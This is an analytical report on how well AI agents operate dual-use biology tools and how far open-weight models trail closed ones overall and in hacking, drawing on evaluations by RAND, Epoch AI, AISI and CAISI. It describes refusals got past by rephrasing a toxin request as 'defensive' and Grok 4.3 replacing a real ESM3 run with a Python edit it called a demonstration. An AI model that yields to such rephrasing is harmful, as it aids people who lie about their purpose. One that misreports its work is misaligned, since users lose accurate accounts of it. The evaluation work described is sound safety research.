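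The researchers built agents from seven models, all from the first four months of 2026. Four were closed (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three were open-weight (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

To test tool selection, the researchers wrote 61 questions. Of these, 32 asked for a tool to perform a plain function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 described a research goal that carried some risk. The agents could search the web and answered each question in two formats, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once by naming a tool without a list. The researchers ran every question three times.

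Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions with the list, and slightly lower without it. Guessing from a list that long would score a few per cent. Scores fell to roughly 30–70% on the questions with a research goal.

Some of that fall came from refusals and content filters, which blocked closed models much more often than open-weight ones. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The researchers wrote the two sets separately, so the questions with a research goal may have been harder. The result is poor evidence that agents struggle to connect a tool to a purpose.

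The refusals were also fragile. While developing the questions, the researchers tried one model that refused to help with a toxin but then offered to recommend a tool if the user restated the goal as defensive. Such a refusal does little to stop someone who lies about their purpose.

### Running it

Lee and colleagues then gave the agents two tools. EVEscape predicts which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies, and ESM3 designs new proteins. Both are useful in medicine, but the index had listed them among the tools whose potential for misuse most needed attention. The agents made ten attempts at each version of a task, working alone for up to four hours each time.

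For EVEscape, the researchers removed the results tables from the published paper and its code. The agent had to recreate the missing scores for a viral protein and add up the ones that applied to a particular variant. An attempt passed only if the total was within 0.01 of the correct value.

Refusals or filters stopped every attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a Lassa virus protein before the models used the tool. GPT-5.5 completed a few attempts with an influenza protein. Many of the other models succeeded most of the time, and their failures often came from a single mistake in an otherwise sensible plan.

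The ESM3 task was to redesign a protein so that less than 90% of its sequence matched the original, while keeping the parts it needs to function. The two proteins were green fluorescent protein, a harmless molecule that makes some jellyfish glow, and a protein from influenza. The researchers checked whether the agent had used the right ESM3 functions and whether the output met basic requirements, such as having the right length, but they did not check whether the new protein would work.

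On the fluorescent protein task, the best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones. The task was too simple to reveal much difference between the top models, so the result doesn't show that they are equally good at biological design.

The mistakes were mostly the kind that a careful colleague would catch:

- Claude Opus 4.7 often got the protein's length wrong because it overlooked a gap in the data file.
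- GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a sequence that began with the wrong amino acid, even though the error was visible in its own output.
- Grok 4.3 often noticed that its machine had no GPU and decided that ESM3 could not run, although its instructions said otherwise. It then edited the sequence with a few lines of Python and called the result a demonstration.

Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the prompt contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. The most detailed prompts helped with the fluorescent protein but made no consistent difference with EVEscape. On the influenza redesign, the agents did worse as the prompts got longer. The researchers suspect that the extra details drew the agents' attention to one source of data when the task needed two. Because the agents mostly had trouble with files and code, a user's knowledge of biology helped less than one might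 expect.

Agents have probably improved a good deal at this kind of work. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI test in which o1 never succeeded at a task with AlphaFold and a fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time. The tasks were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The dates also give a rough upper limit on how long this route takes. ESM3 came out in June 2024, and general models released by April 2026 could operate it without help, so the lag was at most 22 months. It may have been shorter, because nobody ran the same test on earlier models. Today's general models may be able to operate a new tool as soon as it is published.

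A general model can operate a design tool and still produce designs that may not work. The researchers examined three of the best redesigns of the fluorescent protein. These shared between 37% and 55% of their sequence with the original, and software predicted that they would fold into the same barrel shape. But only two of the 17 positions that the researchers considered critical to the protein's function were unchanged in all three designs. Nobody made the proteins, and there is good reason to doubt that they would all glow.

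### What novices gain

Lee and colleagues tested agents without users, so their results don't show how much a model improves a novice's performance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.) They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity.

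Ten of the participants came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they had only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most of them did one long coding task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

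Average accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 is consistent with the two accuracies only if it is also an odds ratio. The accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.5.

The table gives a selection of the scores. Experts could use the internet but not language models.

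| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
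| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the novices had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the result less striking. On several of the tests, even experts scored low because an answer counted only if it picked out every true statement in a list.

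The coding task from ABC-Bench is the closest of these to operating a tool, and it showed the largest gain. Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark where the models didn't help. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, so there was much less for a model to find, and they had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, scoring nearly twice as high on the molecular biology test. The novices seem to have trusted the models too little. Most tried to verify what the models told them, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, but it is weak evidence that people improve on the models' results, because a few participants had found its questions posted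 in full online and the researchers stopped using it early.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, expected their agents to be more reliable if a person stayed involved. Both could be right. A user with no training can ask why a protein has the wrong length, or insist that a program will run without a GPU, but has no good way to choose between two plausible answers about virology and may overrule the correct one. Neither group tested this explanation.

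The two studies also differ on how well safeguards worked. Almost 90% of the novices with models didn't mention any trouble getting past safeguards, whereas refusals and filters repeatedly stopped the newest closed models in the RAND tests. The novices were using models from 2025, before some of the stricter filters, and could rephrase a question when a model refused. The 90% figure is also indirect, since it counts everyone who didn't mention a problem.

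The study was small, with ten people answering all the written questions, and its models are now well over a year old. Newer models probably contribute more, but today's closed models also block more of these requests.

### Why specialised tools keep their lead in biology

General models would not need to run EVEscape if they could learn to predict the effects of mutations as well as it does, but so far even broad biological models have trouble matching narrow ones. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), a survey for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes EVEREST, a benchmark that tests predictions about viral mutations. On this benchmark, tools built specifically for viruses generally beat large models such as Evo 2, which are trained on DNA from many forms of life.

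The follow-up survey, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), reports a similar result from a November 2025 study in *Nature Communications*. General-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting a gene's activity and identifying the mutations that change it.

Both comparisons are limited because fine-tuning the broad models might have closed the gap. EVEREST did not fine-tune its broad models on viral sequences. Neither comparison included the kind of language model that runs chatbots. A model trained mostly on text would presumably do even worse at these predictions on its own, but this is an inference.

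Part of the explanation is the data. Language models learned to program from a vast public stock of code, but laboratories have to measure the effects of mutations, and most such measurements have never been made. Existing measurements mainly cover common proteins and well-studied organisms. Laboratories also use different methods and often fail to record the conditions, so two results that look comparable may not be. A model trained on these results can learn patterns that come from a laboratory's methods as well as from the biology.

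Poor data also holds back specialised tools, but probably less, because their designers can choose one kind of measurement, clean it up and build in what they know about the problem. Sutton would argue that this advantage lasts only until there is enough data and computation for a more general method. Protein structure was the area where biologists had already built a large public archive in a standard format, and this led to AlphaFold.

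The experts Teran interviewed disagree about how much the shortage matters. Some think the necessary data already exists and that a capable enough model could interpret it. Others consider the data too messy and incomplete for any major advance.

Some of the best new data is also private. Isomorphic Labs attributes much of the improvement in its latest drug-design system to data and methods it has not published, and the developers of Boltz have agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. A tool whose advantage comes from a drug company's private data would be much harder for outsiders to match than AlphaFold 3 was.

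Specialised tools are becoming broader. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design program that the University of Washington released in December 2025, does work that used to take several models and is about ten times faster than its predecessor. Other developers have made protein generators that take instructions in ordinary English, though the enzymes they produce don't always work.

AI companies are also building general models around specialised tools. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery, with a plugin that connects it to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in one biology benchmark. OpenAI offers it only to approved users. Some of Teran's experts thought that caution at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed efforts to link language models to outside biological tools.

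That caution has less effect when the tool is free to download and an open-weight model can operate it, as in the RAND tests. Any remaining control would have to be in the tool already, for example because its developers left hazardous data out of its training.

### The laboratory

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues had anything made or tested outside a computer. Most biological designs fail when someone tests them. When the developers of Evo used the model to design new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, only 16 of 302 designs were viable, even though the developers were experienced scientists who had fine-tuned the model and filtered its output. An agent with a tool can produce candidates with very little effort, but someone still has to test them to find the few that work.

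Laboratory work also depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong or working out why a procedure that worked last week now fails. Teran reports mixed early results from studies of whether language models help non-experts with real laboratory work, and considers such trials much more informative about the risk than written tests.

The RAND tests left out some of the computer work too. The researchers had already downloaded and installed both tools, which can be tedious, and each task involved only one of them. A real project would use several in sequence, and an agent that usually succeeds at one step can still fail often over a long series. But the researchers did not try to get around refusals and gave the agents no human help, so a determined user might have done better. They also had no human scores for comparison, so their results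 cannot be used to measure uplift.

General models may come to operate laboratories as they operate software. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments on automated equipment, using the results of each round to plan the next. For now, automated laboratories like Ginkgo's can repeat particular procedures very quickly but cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does. Some of Teran's experts expect systems that design, test and retrain continuously within two to five years, which could remove much of the need for a user with laboratory skills.

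## How far open-weight models trail closed ones overall

The best open-weight models ran ESM3 about as reliably as closed ones in the RAND tests, but on harder tasks they can be most of a year behind. To estimate the overall lag, researchers combine each model's results on many tests into one score, then find when a closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model.

Most recent estimates made this way fall between four and eight months. They vary with the tests researchers use, the models they compare and what they count as a match.

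### One score from many tests

Models from different years have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. A benchmark that was hard in 2023 is too easy to separate today's models, and the 2023 models would score close to zero on many of today's benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes these models comparable with the statistical method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, compares it to chess ratings. Chess puzzles can have ratings as well as players, so two people can be compared even if they have never tried the same puzzles.

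In the index, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

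Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. The calculation produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes their average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, because a score near zero or 100% gives little information about how weak or strong the model is.

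The index's units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To give a rough sense of scale, Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index with estimates by the evaluation group METR of how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a person would need. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of that task length.

A single number works best if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low ECI score.

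### Turning scores into months

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a table of scores from which a lag can be calculated. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94. The first closed model to score that high was GPT-5 (150.00), released on 7 August 2025, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60, higher than both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro (150.21). The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed closed models by only five months.

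These lags differ by three months, even though the models came out two weeks apart and scored less than two points apart, because the closed frontier barely moved between August and November 2025. Another 0.3 points would have taken GLM-5.1 past GPT-5 Pro and cut its lag to under five months. The 90% interval for GLM-5.1's score was more than nine points wide, so the three-month difference means very little.

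It has since disappeared. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which slightly changes the scores of old models too. By 1 September, Epoch AI had GLM-5.1 at 150.85 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.00, so Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to match either of them. The same steps give these lags for other open-weight models:

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI, September 2026 | First closed model to score as high | Lag in months |
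|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.11 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.85 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.24 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |
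| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |

The scores include decimals only so that readers can check the arithmetic. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If the closed models' scores are right, K3 would be seven months behind at the low end of that interval and less than three months behind at the high end. Its actual lag is also slightly longer than the table shows, because Moonshot announced K3 before publishing the weights.

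Epoch AI averages the lag over days so that the result does not depend on single releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and worked out how long ago a closed model had first reached that level. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Based on the May scores, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when Moonshot released it and more than six months behind by the end of the period.

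Epoch AI's averages also depend on what counts as catching up. It resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model beats a closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months under this rule and six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

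The gap in points suggests something similar. It averaged eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so it takes almost seven months to rise eight points. Six months is probably the better single estimate of the lag for early 2026, and four is closer to a lower limit.

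### Has the gap changed?

Epoch AI's published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are about a year (2024), three months (October 2025) and four months (May 2026). These figures don't support the conclusion that open-weight models caught up quickly and then slipped back a little.

The three-month figure from Epoch AI is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, which includes much of the period when the earlier estimate was a year, so at least part of the drop must come from the change in method. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how much the method matters. On the September scores, it was the first open-weight model to beat the original GPT-4, which was 16 months old by then, so the lag measured forwards from GPT-4 was 16 months. But closed models had improved so little in the meantime that the first one to score higher than Llama 3.1-405B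 was only a month old, which makes the lag one month when measured backwards from Llama.

The rise from three months to four is no more informative, because it compares an average over almost three years with one over five months. The average gap was seven points in the first estimate and eight in the second, a difference well within the uncertainty.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, had no overall estimate newer than May's. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* puts the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine, a range that was debated. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is at least four months behind closed models and guesses six. Both estimates are compatible with the 4.4 months in the table, given that figure's uncertainty.

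Mowshowitz adds that the frontier now advances faster than it used to. It rose by six points a year on the ECI before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. A six-month lag used to mean a gap of about three points and now means about seven, so users of open-weight models can fall further behind in what they can do even if the lag stays the same.

SemiAnalysis has the strongest evidence that the gap is shrinking. It divides recent history into eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each one. In the reasoning era, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months. But the trend rests on one or two comparisons per era, and the choice of closed model affects the result. SemiAnalysis starts the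 agent era with Opus 4.5 because of how well that model worked in practice, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher on its tests.

Results on WeirdML suggested the opposite in 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML's tasks, and that they had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 models 11 months after o1-preview. On the ECI, however, DeepSeek-R1 beat o1-preview after four months. WeirdML is a single benchmark of 19 tasks, and the paper calls its conclusions tentative.

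### CAISI's longer estimate

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. That gap appears to be twice Epoch AI's figure of four months.

Most of the disagreement is about what to measure. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro also scores just below GPT-5 and is 8.5 months behind, so Epoch AI and CAISI agree about that model. But Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier with a better ECI score, and Epoch AI's average uses only the best open-weight model each day. CAISI also compared Chinese models with American ones. When Epoch AI made that comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

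CAISI's evaluation and the ECI also give similar lags for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old at the time. The September ECI scores imply a lag of seven months.

CAISI's statistical model is similar to Epoch AI's but simpler. It assigns a difficulty to each task instead of each benchmark and has no separate slopes. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each plus or minus 28. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

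The weighting matters because the gap differs so much between fields. If CAISI had counted only mathematics, it would have found hardly any gap, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on three tests and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

An earlier evaluation also had mixed results. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4, which was then six months old. Kimi scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, while Opus 4 scored 82.2%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects, Kimi scored 56.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%. A single estimate of Kimi's overall lag would overstate the gap in mathematics and understate it in software.

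### Tuning to public benchmarks

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much more useful. The crudest way is to train on the benchmark's questions. SemiAnalysis describes a subtler way, which is to train the model with reinforcement learning on practice tasks built to closely resemble the benchmark. The model gets better at those tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to slightly different work.

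DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro make it look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But the company's technical paper puts the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind.

To make the comparison fair, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked. It also used tests whose questions are not public. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and the result is checked on hidden test cases.

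The table compares PortBench with three public tests, using scores from both CAISI evaluations.

| Model | PortBench (private) | SWE-Bench Verified | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS-AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, closed | 78% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, closed | 60% | 79% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, closed | 41% | 73% | 87% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight | 44% | 74% | 90% | 97% |
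| GLM-5.2, open-weight | 42% | 75% | 91% | 99% |

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 trailed the older Opus 4.6 by about four points on SWE-Bench Verified and about 18 on PortBench. One would expect the larger gap on PortBench if Z.ai had tuned its model to public coding tests.

However, the closed model GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as the two Chinese models on both software tests, and CAISI rated it slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro overall. PortBench may simply be hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones, while SWE-Bench Verified has become too easy to do so. Tuning could still have raised all three models' public scores, but these results don't suggest that the Chinese developers tuned more than OpenAI did.

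Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public ones. If so, its lag estimates are too short, because the index relies on many public benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the problem of developers publishing only their best results but doesn't help if developers have trained a model on something very like the test.

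Outsiders can't check whether a private test's questions are fair or its grading is right. Scores also depend on the test setup. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how to lay out the answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. For a model four or five points behind the frontier, a change like that could add months to the measured lag.

### The lag on a single graphics card

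Nearly all the open-weight models discussed so far need a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. It has not published an update, but the September ECI scores include two models small enough to fit.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released on 14 April 2026, scores 145.03. It has 35 billion weights, so it fits on one GPU after quantisation. The first closed models to score as high were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released almost exactly a year earlier. The 90% interval for Qwen's score corresponds to a lag of eight to 16 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month as Qwen, scores 142.40, just below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, so it lags by more than 15 months.

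A year is at the slow end of Epoch AI's 2025 range, so small models may have fallen somewhat further behind as frontier progress sped up. The evidence comes from only two models, though, and better small ones may have come out since. Quantisation can also make a model slightly worse, and the published scores may come from more precise versions.

Qwen's score gives one example of the time between the three stages. The first closed model to reach that score was o3, in April 2025. The first open-weight model to reach it was Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights, about seven months later in November 2025. Qwen, which can run at home on a single card, reached it about five months after that. These dates are approximate, because other models came within half a point somewhat earlier in the first two stages.

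### What benchmark lags miss

All these lags start from the day a closed developer released its model, but the model usually exists for some time before that. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. Some models are never released, and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results. Open-weight models therefore trail the best systems inside closed companies by more than the published lag, possibly by several months more.

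Average scores also hide differences in reliability. Suppose two models each score 90% on a test, and so get the same credit for it in the ECI. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while the other has a one in ten chance of failing any given task. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but has to check all of the second model's work.

Benchmark results don't settle which model is better for everyday work. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own combination of tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and partly to the limits of benchmarks. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot reported all of K3's scores at maximum effort, where K3 typically uses many more tokens than Fable does in similar tests.

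New kinds of test can also give a different lag. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported on a benchmark that uses photographs to test how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. The lag for a skill like this is unknown until somebody builds a test for it. The ECI also leaves out benchmarks that rank models by comparing them with each other, such as WebDev Arena, because it needs scores between 0 and 1. An overall lag of four or six months is very weak evidence about when an open-weight model will be able to help with practical laboratory skills.

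## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking

An average over many skills is a poor guide to any one of them, so several groups measured hacking separately in 2026. Most estimated that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Defenders can use closed models during that time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same skill without safeguards.

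### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as flaw-finding, web security and cryptography. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Twenty-five require one to three years of experience in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

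Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. It kept up with them at all four levels of difficulty, though eight expert tasks are too few to show a small difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

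AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The open-weight models were further behind here. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then it stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new. AISI's overall estimate of a four to seven month lag is therefore right for GLM-5.2 on both tests, but too short for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the network.

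AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill to get past the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, ordinary training on long office or programming tasks might fix the problem, and the model would get better at hacking without its developer working on hacking.

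In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The gap seems to have narrowed since, although the 2026 estimate rests on only two models. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI could not tell from the July results whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

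CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, four months behind the frontier. It had judged the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, six months behind, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. Neither institute found it as strong at hacking as some early reactions suggested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), for example, said its abilities as an agent rivalled those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

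The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make more than 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help on tasks the model sometimes completes, but they would help much less on tasks where it nearly always gets stuck in the same place.

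### The joint test of Kimi K3

The next open-weight model to lead on general benchmarks, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July. AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the simulated network and ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and taking full control of the target.

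| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | – | 1 in 10 | up to 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 got all its credit on ExploitBench for partial progress. An expert might be able to finish what the model started, but someone without those skills would be left with something that doesn't work. For them, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models was much larger than the scores of 32% and 76% indicate.

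On the network, by contrast, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, Kimi K3 would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two. The simulated network has no defenders, so failed attempts only use up tokens, but on a real network the first few might expose the attacker.

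Kimi K3 was probably no more than five to eight months behind closed models in hacking. This is a rough limit based on AISI's earlier comparisons, because the joint assessment does not convert its results into months. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had matched closed models from February on short tasks and from November on the network. On the general index described in the previous section, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind.

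AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and the public cannot use them in that form. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Earlier open-weight models behaved similarly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it. For someone without approved access, the best hacking model available may therefore be an open-weight one, even when several closed models are more skilled. Defenders can use the lag to judge how long they have to prepare, but it can overstate the advantage an ordinary customer gets from closed models.

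### Mythos Preview, April 2026

The best-documented case of a hacking skill spreading to open-weight models began with the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, so its hacking ability came from more general training.

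At first, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to compare Mythos Preview well with other models, so Anthropic demonstrated the model's ability by having it look for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, followed soon afterwards. Without them, later claims that an open-weight model had caught up would have depended largely on anecdotes.

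Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This gives reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but its skill was still real, since AISI counted both models among the largest jumps it had seen. The starting date for measuring the lag is also more secure, because closed models reached this level in April whether one counts from Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

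For a while, open-weight models did not match closed ones at hacking. In an article about the July break-in at Hugging Face, Epoch AI wrote that open-weight models did not yet have the hacking ability of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled who could use models with that ability.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

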